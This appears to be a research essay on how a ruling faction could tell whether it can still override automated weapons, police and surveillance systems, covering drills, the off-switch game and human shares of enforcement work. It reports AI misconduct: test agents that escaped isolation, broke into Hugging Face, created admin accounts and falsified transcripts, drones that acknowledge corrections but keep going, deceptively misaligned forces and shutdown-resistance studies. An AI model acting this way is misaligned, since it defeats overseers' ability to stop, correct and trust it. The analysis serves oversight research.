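# Measuring whether a faction can still override its own automated forces

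## What it takes to override an automated force

An automated force consists of weapons, robots, surveillance systems and command software that do the work of soldiers and police with little or no human labour. Researchers in AI governance have begun to ask what happens when a ruler, a junta, a party or a company's leadership comes to depend on one. Most of their work concerns the people who would face such a force. A narrower question is whether its commander can still stop it, and how anyone would know.

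A hypothetical president came to power by force and has since replaced most of his guards, police and soldiers with AI-run systems. Drones patrol the capital, robots guard the palace and the armouries, and software flags suspects, assigns patrols and relays orders. The systems obey him for three years, then one night begin arresting members of his cabinet. He orders the systems to stand down. The command console shows that the order was received, but the arrests continue. His generals still have a few hundred ceremonial troops, whose radios run over the same network as the drones.

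The president's case is invented, and armies today still rely on human soldiers for most of their work. But a scenario in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, ends in much the same way, with robots around the White House and human commanders unable to countermand them. The robots in that scenario secretly obey the head of a government AI project, while those in the president's case obey nobody.

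A faction is a group that holds or seeks power over a state and commands its own means of coercion, such as the president and his inner circle. Override means making an automated force stop or change course when it would otherwise continue. During those three years the president gave thousands of orders, but as far as he knows, none of them conflicted with what the systems would have done anyway. He therefore learned very little from their obedience about whether he could override them.

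An override is nominal if it is a formal right or technical switch that works only while the automated force complies, and enforceable if humans can impose it even when the force does not comply. The president had a nominal override and mistook it for an enforceable one.

The literature on military AI comes close to making this distinction. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which the operator has enough awareness, enough room to decide and a capacity to intervene. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) notes that time pressure and complexity may leave human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". Both focus on an operator who is too rushed or too poorly informed to step in. But even a well-informed operator with plenty of time has only nominal override if the system can ignore what he does.

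An automated force can also ignore part of a commander's order, which is harder to spot than ignoring all of it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes "correction absorption", in which an AI agent formally accepts a correction but replans around it, so its behaviour hardly changes. In the paper's worked example, which uses made-up numbers, drones are watching a river crossing when an adversary feeds them false data about a target. The commander tells them to disregard it. Two of the three deceived drones comply fully, but the third acknowledges the instruction and shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the false target. A commander who counted only acknowledgements would wrongly conclude that all three had fully complied.

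### Three routes of override

A route of override is one complete way to impose an override, from the decision until the force stops. A faction has three routes: giving a stop order that the force obeys, cutting off the force's supplies, and using human force against it.

A stop order is the easiest and fastest override, but unlike the others it needs the automated force to comply. Engineers can reduce that need. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a hard-coded remote off-switch under human control, so that stopping them doesn't depend on a neural network having learned to obey. A switch that physically cuts power to a robot's motors would be enforceable, provided the signal arrives and nobody has tampered with the hardware. These conditions get harder to meet as automation spreads. If robots repair the robots and software manages the radio links, the switch works only as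 long as the force maintains it properly, so the override becomes nominal again even though the switch itself hasn't changed.

Partial obedience may not be enough either. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that a plotter with the secret loyalty of only 10% of a military's AI systems could win if the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis. Likewise, if a ruler orders the systems to stand down and only 90% obey, the remaining 10% are the only armed force left in the capital.

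Cutting off supplies does not require the force to obey. Drones need electricity or fuel, guns need ammunition, and the software needs computers and network links. Whoever controls these supplies can cut them off. This route is slow because the force can run on stored supplies for a while, and this route also depends on humans physically holding the power stations and depots. If automated forces guard a substation, someone has to get past them first, which is the third route.

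Human force means people who can disable, capture or destroy the machines. It requires no cooperation from the automated force. There must be enough people who know how to do the job and are willing to do it, and their weapons and communications must work without the systems they are fighting. The president's ceremonial troops would fail even if they met the other requirements, because their radios depend on those systems.

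If one of these routes works and the machines stop, the president has no guards, police or army, and his rivals, foreign governments and the crowd outside all know it. A faction that cannot survive the loss of its automated force dare not use its override, so it is little better off than a faction without one. An assessment therefore also has to consider who would patrol the streets and guard the ministries the next day, and whether enough people would cooperate for the state to function.

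Rulers have lost power before because they didn't meet that last condition. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where dissatisfaction with a military regime was so widespread that it ended up handing power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers had the guns but needed the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson argues that powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a regime lacked. But a regime that had done without its officials and police for years would have to win them back just as it switched off the systems that had replaced them.

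A faction need not stop its whole force at once. Override includes changing course, and the faction might halt one unit while the others keep protecting the faction. This helps only if the units don't all share the same faults. Researchers at Forethought doubt that the faults would stay separate. They argue that if AI systems from one developer design most of a country's military systems in a hurry, they may reuse the same software across them, and a few vulnerabilities could then compromise the majority.

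### Where the worry comes from

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly about AI that obeys too well. They point out that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and that AI systems loyal to a single person would remove that check. They discuss the opposite failure only briefly in their Forethought report. People who do not realise they have failed to align their AI might attempt a coup with "deceptively misaligned" systems, which appear to comply while pursuing their own aims. Such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves.

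The authors add that people are less likely to stage a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. If plotters avoid systems they can see are disloyal, the rulers who end up depending on disloyal systems will mostly be those who believe their systems are loyal. Asking rulers how confident they are would therefore be a poor way to measure whether they can still override their forces.

The report also argues that, after a successful coup, automation could let the new leader replace all the humans around him, "including their closest allies", with loyal AI. The report treats this as a danger to everybody else, because it would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree and could lead to atrocities. It also endangers the leader, because those allies are the people he would send to the substation or the barracks if the machines stopped obeying. Each ally he replaces makes him less dependent on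 other people's consent but leaves him fewer people to carry out the third route.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument. It holds that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If they stop needing that labour and thought, deliberate steering weakens too. The paper describes two ways in which security forces tie a government to human interests. First, a government has to avoid antagonising its soldiers and police, or doing too much harm to the population they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Second, soldiers and police can refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. AI could weaken both ties. The paper's nearest historical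 evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or other external income and can be less responsive to its citizens because it does not need their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues write about humanity at large, so some of their argument needs adapting to a ruling clique. A ruler has leverage over human troops because they want things from him, such as pay, promotion or protection from prosecution. An automated force instead needs power, parts and computing, and if other machines supply those, the ruler has nothing to withhold. Kulveit and colleagues touch on this outcome when they imagine states in which humans nominally hold sovereignty but high-level decisions are disconnected from citizens "and even politicians".

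Autocrats worry constantly about their own guards, and some who understood the risk of an automated force would probably keep a human one in reserve. But the fear of coups also gives them a reason to automate. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, AI systems do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, "if successfully controlled". That would appeal strongly to a ruler who has survived plots by his officers, but he cannot easily check whether the condition holds. Competition with other states adds to the pressure to automate, since human soldiers may come to look slow and expensive.

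The arguments in both works rest on incentives and historical parallels, and neither work includes a case of a ruler losing control of an automated force. The arguments are good reason to want a warning sign, but they are not evidence that the loss will happen and give no basis for estimating its probability.

### Four tests for an indicator

A useful warning sign has to track whether the faction can still enforce an override, change before that ability is permanently lost, be observable, and be hard to fake.

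Most of the obvious measures fail the first test. The president could have shown a visitor a perfect record of obeyed orders, a signed decree making him commander of every drone, and a red button. All three would have looked the same the day before he lost control as they had three years earlier. A measure of enforceable override should get worse when, for example, the last human repair crew leaves, even if the machines still obey every order.

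The second test is whether an indicator changes while a faction can still regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, so dependence or a temporary interruption of control does not qualify. There may be years between heavy dependence and final loss when a faction could still retrain a police force or take back a power station. A refused stop order is a clear signal, but it may come only at the end of that period, too late to be useful. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, have the same concern about armed forces in general. They expect the decreases in human control to be subtle, and think people might not detect them until they have already ceded authority.

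How observable a measure is depends on who is looking. The president can order an inspection of his own armouries, while a foreign intelligence service can perhaps count barracks from a satellite. A measure that only the automated force can report on is barely observable, because the force would be supplying the data for its own test.

More than one party has a motive to fake evidence that the faction can override its force. A misaligned force might produce reassuring data. Officers might report that the human reserve is ready because the president wants to hear it. The faction itself would like its rivals to believe that it is in control. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI-enabled nuclear command system that shows its operators tidy logs of authentications and confirmations from an ally while its actual reasoning discounts the ally and moves towards a first strike. They contrast AI with older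 arms control, where inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as measuring neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25. AI has no accepted equivalent yet, which is one reason to prefer indicators based on people, buildings and fuel over those based on software behaviour.

### No validated index

A search found no index of this capacity that had been validated against real cases in which override worked or failed. It found two scoring schemes for individual military systems, but neither fills this gap.

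In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score cyber weapons on five dimensions: how well the deploying state can understand the weapon, predict it, override it and audit it afterwards, and how much time the state has to intervene. They built the scheme because they found no published scoring method for comparing systems. Override gets the largest weight, 0.30 out of 1, partly because the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to halt them with a stop button or something similar. A weapon scores 0 on override if there is no way to abort, 0.5 if aborting needs a channel that may be unavailable during the operation, and 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time. These criteria mostly describe the channel, so someone scoring from public records, as the paper does for eleven documented operations, could give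 a weapon full marks without knowing whether it would stop on command. Nayak and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and did not fit them to data.

The other scheme is Sahoo's Control Quality Score, a continuously updated number equal to the lowest of six measures. These include how much behaviour changes after a correction and what fraction of a swarm still responds. It is better than the first scheme at catching a drone that acknowledges a correction but carries on as before. When the score falls below 0.4, software outside the agents' control restricts the tools they can use, which would count as enforceable override as long as the agents could not reach that software. But the score mostly measures how well the agents are cooperating, and does not cover what the commander could do if they stopped, or whether his side would survive it. Sahoo demonstrates it on a single invented 45-minute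 surveillance mission.

Measures for whole societies are even less developed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the role of AI in security apparatuses, among other political indicators, but leave open the question of at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised. Nearly a year and a half later, Fujimoto and Benz raised the same question about the military and asked for a formal framework to define the problem clearly.

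The candidate measures of override therefore come from older fields. Safety engineers have long worked with emergency stops and with running plants by hand when the automation fails. Military analysts count soldiers and work out how long it takes to train new ones. Scholars of coups study which units answer to whom, and arms control inspectors have learned to verify what governments would rather hide. All of them designed their measures for other purposes. For example, this president needed to know whether he had enough soldiers left to act against the machines, but coup scholars usually study whether soldiers will turn against their ruler.

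## What a test of the stop order can show

The most direct way to find out whether a faction can override its automated force is to order the force to stop and time what happens. The response time has four parts. Someone has to notice that the force is doing something wrong (detection) and decide to stop it (decision). The order then has to reach the machines (transmission), and the machines have to come to a halt (execution). The override arrives in time only if

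detection + decision + transmission + execution < time until the harm is irreversible

How quickly a stop order must take effect depends on the harm. If drones open fire on a crowd, the limit is a few seconds. If robots lock up cabinet members, the limit may be days, because the president can still free the prisoners as long as they are alive. A faction therefore needs a separate time limit for each kind of harm.

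An ordinary drill measures only the time between sending the stop order and the forces halting. If the president schedules a drill for noon on Tuesday, he already knows what he will stop and has already decided to stop it. He may find that the patrols halt within 20 seconds, but he learns nothing about how long his staff would take to notice a real problem or agree that it was serious.

### The July 2026 incident

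Real incidents can supply the missing parts, and one from July 2026 is unusually well documented. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It meant to keep the agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) off the internet and apart from one another. They got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an outside research organisation, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. OpenAI was in roughly the president's position, since it owned a force that was carrying out an attack nobody at the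 company had ordered.

The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives times for most of the response, in UTC.

| Part of the response | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 July, 04:38: agents first obtain internal Hugging Face data | 19 July, 12:03: OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| Decision and transmission | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin stopping the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
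| Execution | 19 July, 17:37 | By 23 July: staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model family | up to about 4 days |

Agents copied Hugging Face's source code at 00:50 on 13 July, about 44 hours after they first obtained internal data. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords but could not take back copied code, so a stop order had to take effect within those 44 hours to prevent that harm. The alert came more than six days after the code was copied, and it was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face's. Staff found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face only on 20 July.

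The agents kept working while staff investigated the alert. They read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account for themselves, and one finished its assigned task three minutes before staff began stopping the tests. Staff deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning. The end date in the table is too early, because OpenAI later found another version of the model and shut it down on 29 July. Timing that ends when the first machines halt will therefore understate how long execution takes. It should continue until people have found every copy and removed any access the machines have given themselves.

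Slow detection was only part of the problem. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July OpenAI took the software that the agents had broken into offline, but resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response. A conventional drill would not have exposed the 27 June mistake, because a drill begins after somebody has decided to stop.

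OpenAI has since changed the default. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it designed that monitoring knowing what the attack looked like. A company that pauses a test loses some research time, but the president would find such a rule harder to follow because pausing his guards after every unexplained alert would leave the palace unguarded.

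OpenAI's stop order came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an unexpected external process probably killed them, but does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It had no authority over the agents but could still stop them by cutting off their access, much as a faction might cut off a force's supplies.

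If someone at OpenAI had sent a stop order at 01:29 that night, they would have concluded that it worked. Machines stop for many reasons, so a drill needs to compare how often they stop after an order with how often they stop without one.

The test also needs a clock that the force cannot alter, such as a camera or a power meter outside its control. METR estimates that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although all the cases it found were small experiments. The response times in the table above call for the same caution because they rest on OpenAI's own account. METR's reviewers worked from agents' messages and transcripts for the days of the attack, but their review did not cover OpenAI's response.

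Faster detection may require AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to help detect an intrusion, then used others to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers. A faction would likewise need monitoring software that is independent of its automated force, because a fault in the force may otherwise also affect the alarm.

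### The off-switch game

Once the order arrives, the machines still have to obey it, unless someone can cut their power physically. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have a reason to. Their model has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the human, which is negative if the action would do harm. It wants only what is good for the human, but it doesn't know U exactly. It can do one of three things:

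- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The expected value is E[U], the average of U over everything the robot considers possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the off switch if U is negative, so the result is worth U or 0, whichever is greater. The expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

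Waiting is never the worse choice, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, so its average is at least as large as the average of U and at least 0. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better.

Suppose a palace robot suspects a minister of plotting and is considering an arrest. It puts a 60% chance on the arrest being worth +10 to the president and a 40% chance on −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot asks first and the president knows the truth, he allows the good arrest and forbids the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to him.

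Now suppose the robot is certain that the arrest is worth +10. Acting and waiting are then both worth 10, so it gains nothing by asking. If it also expects the president to make the wrong choice 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.5 and the robot does better by ignoring him. With the same 5% error rate, the uncertain robot still gets 5.5 from waiting and 2 from acting, and it would keep deferring until the president was wrong 40% of the time.

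Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, so E[π′] roughly measures how good the human's judgement is. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of learning from a human who knows something the robot doesn't, and it falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does. The second is the loss from letting the human overrule a guess that may well have been right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler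 an off switch.

The result does not depend on the normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human with limited rationality and finds that the robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, though uncertainty may not be enough.

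By this logic, the president's position may have worsened during his three years of apparent control, because the software's incentive to accept a stop order would have weakened even as its record of obedience grew. After processing thousands of his decisions, it would have had less left to learn about what he wanted. If it also had better information than his briefings gave him, it would have had reason to expect him to make mistakes.

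Keeping the machines uncertain can make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants does less good for the human, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A faction rushing to outdo its rivals would be tempted to buy the more confident system.

This is also a favourable case, because the robot's objective in the game is whatever the human wants. A force with other aims would gain nothing from the president's judgement and might comply only while disobedience was risky. The game has only one human, so it doesn't show what a machine should do when two members of a junta disagree. Finally, the robot learns about its objective only from whether the human presses the switch, whereas a surveillance system has many other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other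 sources might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

A drill tests only some of what an obedient machine must do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements: people can safely turn the machine off with its shutdown mechanism, the machine neither blocks nor triggers that mechanism, and it otherwise does its job effectively. The president can test the first by pressing the button. To check the second, someone has to inspect everything between the button and the machines, including any part the machines maintain.

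### How current models respond

The evidence on today's AI models is mixed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told models partway through a task that continuing would trigger their shutdown, then counted how often they managed to continue anyway. The paper accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but adds that most of the results for the twelve other models could well be evidence against widespread resistance.

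A broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found two studies of self-preservation and rated the property "weakly plausible". Both studies put models in conspicuous, artificial emergencies, where a model might have been playing a role or solving the problem as set. Neither tested for quieter behaviour, such as hiding a capability or gathering resources long before any shutdown. This gap matters to a faction because automated forces that resisted in these ways would still pass its drills.

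Researchers also disagree about what resistance reveals. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests in which a small model had to choose between continuing and stopping in made-up scenarios, and warns that a choice to continue does not show a motive of self-preservation. The president can mostly leave that question to the researchers, because a drone that ignores him is equally out of his control whether it is finishing its patrol or trying to survive.

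A greater concern is that behaviour can change sharply with the setting. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Similarly, if a drill differs from a real crisis in ways the machines can detect, their compliance in the drill may be a poor guide to their compliance in the crisis.

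### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the president thinks there is a 50% chance that he has enforceable override. If he does, the force passes a stop drill with probability 0.99, the remaining 1% being ordinary faults. If he doesn't, the force still complies in drills with probability 0.90, because nothing in a drill gives it much reason to disobey. He runs a drill and it passes. His new estimate should be

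(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 52%

A failure would lower the estimate to (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10), or about 9%. The numbers are invented, but a failure will shift the estimate much more than a pass whenever both kinds of force nearly always pass. The president should therefore take a failure very seriously and hardly change his mind after a pass.

Ten passes in a row would raise his estimate to about 72% if each drill were an independent test, but the drills probably aren't independent. Suppose the 0.90 means that nine out of ten forces outside his control pass every drill, and the tenth fails every one. Then the probability of ten passes is 0.90 if he lacks enforceable override. If he has it, ordinary faults reduce the probability of ten passes to 0.99 to the tenth power, which is also about 0.90. Ten perfect drills would therefore leave his estimate at about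 50%, where it started.

A better test must be likely to fail a force outside the president's control. One option is to make the drill look real by ordering a stop without warning in the middle of an operation that the force has been pursuing hard. If that cut the uncontrolled force's chance of passing from 0.90 to 0.50, a pass would raise the estimate to 66%. However, the president would have difficulty knowing whether the force believed the order was real, and a force that can tell drills from emergencies will pass however realistic the drill looks to him.

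Human engineers could also pull a robot from service at random, load it with software written to ignore stop orders, and see whether the power switch still halts it. Unlike an ordinary drill, this tests whether the president can stop a machine that ignores orders to stop. If the robot would pass with probability 0.95 when override is enforceable and 0.20 when it isn't, a pass would raise his estimate that override is enforceable to about 83%. But the engineers' software might be easier to stop than the real force's, and the test covers only one robot on one day, so they would have to repeat it on robots chosen by people.

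Ordinary drills are still useful for testing the people involved. If staff receive an unexplained alert and don't know it is an exercise, they have to notice it, argue about it and decide what to do, and an observer can time each step. OpenAI's experience suggests these steps can take far longer than sending the order.

All of these tests have drawbacks. A rival who learns the date of a full shutdown can plan around it. Stopping one district at a time is safer but may miss faults that appear only when every unit receives the order at once. In a surprise drill, an unexplained order for the palace guard to stand down looks just like the start of a coup, and human officers may react accordingly. Frequent drills give the machines more examples from which to learn what a drill looks like.

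A refusal is the most informative result of the test and also the most damaging. If the president orders a stop and the force refuses, he learns that he lacks control, but he also shows the force that he is prepared to switch it off. Before running a drill that might fail, he needs people who could stop the machines some other way.

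## The share of enforcement work done by humans

A faction that cannot rely on its stop order needs people who can cut off the machines' supplies or fight the machines. A simple way to check whether it still has enough such people is to calculate the human share, which is the fraction of enforcement work that people do. The human share falls as a faction automates, so it could give an early warning. But different ways of counting enforcement work can give very different answers.

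Suppose a junta rules a neighboring country of 10 million people and has automated less than the president has. It has 200,000 enforcement posts, which are jobs that a person or a machine could fill, such as guarding a ministry or repairing drones. People fill 40% of the posts, and nine in ten of those people are clerks, mechanics, camera operators and others who carry no weapon. The junta therefore has 8,000 armed people, and it also has 72,000 armed machines.

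| Unit of work | People | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 80,000 | 200,000 | 40% |
| Armed posts | 8,000 | 80,000 | 10% |
| Missions last month | 150,000 | 600,000 | 25% |
| Uses of force last month | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |

The junta could truthfully report any of these percentages, and would choose the 40% if it wanted to reassure its allies. But none of the percentages measures whether the junta could stop the machines. If only 500 mechanics know how to replace the drones' batteries, they may matter more than all 8,000 armed people, yet they hold only 0.25% of the posts.

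### How much of the work machines do in 2026

No real force is as automated as the junta's. Ukraine's army is short of soldiers and has been giving some of their work to machines. Its figures show how much the choice of unit matters. By 20 August 2026, its ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The pace is rising quickly. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) gives 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January, 25,143 in August and 31,398 in October, though it credits the first two figures to the National Guard and the last to the armed forces as a whole.

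Few ground robot missions involve fighting. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole battalion of ground robots, about 95% of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and 2% are combat. Counting missions would therefore suggest that ground robots had taken over a large part of the war, even though they account for very little of the use of force.

The same brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of dead and wounded soldiers, while UA.News puts the robots' share of all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3%. Both figures could be true, because a robot may carry a wounded soldier only across the most exposed ground, and many units have few robots or none. A faction's human share can likewise be high across the country but zero in the brigade that guards the capital.

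Aerial drones do far more of the killing. According to official Ukrainian figures in Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026), drones caused 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties in September, or about 71%. Oleksiy Melnyk, a former defence official whom Kyiv Independent cites elsewhere, estimates 70% to 80%. Oliynyk (2026), in *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*, reports that the defence minister claimed in June that drones caused more than 90% of "enemy losses", but the minister may have been counting equipment as well as soldiers. All these figures come from the Ukrainian side, and Ukrainian units have a reason to claim as many strikes as possible because each confirmed strike earns them points they can exchange for equipment.

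Counting personnel gives a different result again. Ukraine's specialist drone units are a small fraction of its armed forces, but in Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*, their commander, Robert Brovdi, credits them with more than a third of Russian casualties. For November, UA.News' *New Record* (2026) credits them with 20,025 of 68,104, or 29%.

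Most of the drones behind the 71% have human pilots, so humans do more than 29% of the killing. Brovdi says that "for one pilot to make a kill, a whole machine must work behind him", by which he means surveillance, electronic warfare and other support. Ground robots need people too. *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) reports that a Ukrainian brigade announced an assault using only robots and drones in December 2024, but its spokesman told reporters that dispersed crews had coordinated them from behind the front. Ryan (2026) describes a much larger offensive this autumn in which robots supported the infantry by clearing obstacles, laying mines and firing grenades, but did not replace it. So far Ukraine has mainly used these machines to move its people out of the line of fire.

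Figures on policing are scarcer, but some evidence suggests that AI reduces police hiring. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest in Chinese prefectures with records of local police purchases. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. A year after buying the technology, departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

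The software also seems to have done some of the work of keeping order. Beraja and colleagues tested this using kinds of weather that make protests more likely. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less. Where they had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by other government agencies had no clear effect, so the result is probably not just because better-run prefectures buy more technology.

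This study measured hiring, so it doesn't show how far police numbers fell. A force that recruits less may take years to shrink, as older officers retire. Still, the shift from patrols to desks would matter to a faction even if the total stayed the same, because a patrol officer can hold a building or remove a robot's battery, while a desk officer mostly reads what the software shows him.

### Which tasks people could withhold

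An enforcement role is one of the tasks that turn an order into coercion, such as guarding, arresting, targeting, arming or repairing. To find out what leverage its people have, a faction can list the roles the force cannot act without, then ask what would happen if everyone in one of those roles stopped work.

Let h be the share of a role that people do, and s the fraction of their work that machines could take over in the time available. If the people stop, the capacity left in that role is

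1 − h × (1 − s)

The force needs all its essential roles, so it can do no more than the weakest of them allows. If people in every role stop work together, the capacity left to the whole force is the lowest value in the list. For the junta, allowing the machines one week to adjust, the list might be:

| Essential role | h | s | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving arrests | 100% | 100% | 100% |
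| Patrolling and arresting | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Loading weapons | 30% | 50% | 85% |
| Repairing machines | 60% | 10% | 46% |

People approve every arrest, but their refusal would change nothing because the software could issue the approvals itself. The mechanics do only 60% of the repairs, yet they have the most leverage because the machines could take over just a tenth of their work within a week. A mechanics' strike still would not be an override, because the force would weaken gradually as machines broke down, and 46% of the 72,000 armed machines, or about 33,000, would remain. For an override, the junta needs at least one essential role in which h is close to 100% and s is close to 0.

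The human share, s, is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody knows how well the machines can manage without people until people stop working. The junta could send its mechanics home for a week and count how many machines stayed in service. That would be a better test than relying on an estimate from the force's own planning software, although a misaligned force might do the repairs badly on purpose to make the junta think it still needed mechanics.

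A junta that fears a coup has the most reason to automate the mechanics' jobs, because mechanics who can stop work on the machines can also do so to oppose the junta. If it automated those jobs but kept thousands of clerks and drivers, the human share of its enforcement work would barely change.

Most of Ukraine's ground robots pass this test for now because they need human drivers. War on the Rocks describes supply and evacuation routes of 15 to 20 kilometres that can require hours of uninterrupted control. If the video link breaks, the robot may be stuck in a crater. In the formula, h is near 100% for driving and s is near 0.

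A mission that Ukraine's Lava regiment reported in October 2026 suggests how that could change. A supply robot covered a 20-kilometre route in combat conditions, and its AI drove 93% of the way. *93% of route without operator*, published by the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, gives the regiment's own account. An operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres and could change the route or speed along the way. Before the mission, another robot had travelled the route with a laser scanner to build a 3D model of it. The news agency UNIAN passed on a report that the supply robot had travelled "without human intervention", which the regiment's account contradicts.

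People drove 1.4 kilometres, or 7% of the distance. But if the robot could not have driven those kilometres alone, the operator could have stopped the delivery by refusing to drive them. People who do a small share of the work can therefore still have a complete veto, as long as their share includes something the machine cannot do or avoid.

The regiment wants to reduce this dependence. The officer who commands its robots says that the operator is becoming a dispatcher instead of a driver, and that one dispatcher should eventually manage several robots. He also values the AI because it makes robots less dependent on a continuous link such as Starlink. This helps when Russia jams the signal, but it also means that a robot without a link can keep operating when its own side wants to call it back.

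Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which four ground vehicles searched rolling country in Kentucky in mid-October. An operator sent them to an area where there might be a threat. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, and one fired a simulated rocket at a target about 300 yards away, but a human had to approve each engagement.

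Here people did almost none of the driving and gave all the approvals to fire. The approver could enforce a veto only if the weapon physically could not fire without him, but the human share of approvals would be 100% whether or not that was the case.

### People who approve without deciding

An approver with a working veto may still not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that, for this reason, putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. The automated system made errors in tracking and identifying aircraft, and the organisation's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

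In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested who is most prone to this bias. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to identify aircraft with help from an adviser described as either a human or an AI. They also varied how competent and well tested the adviser was said to be.

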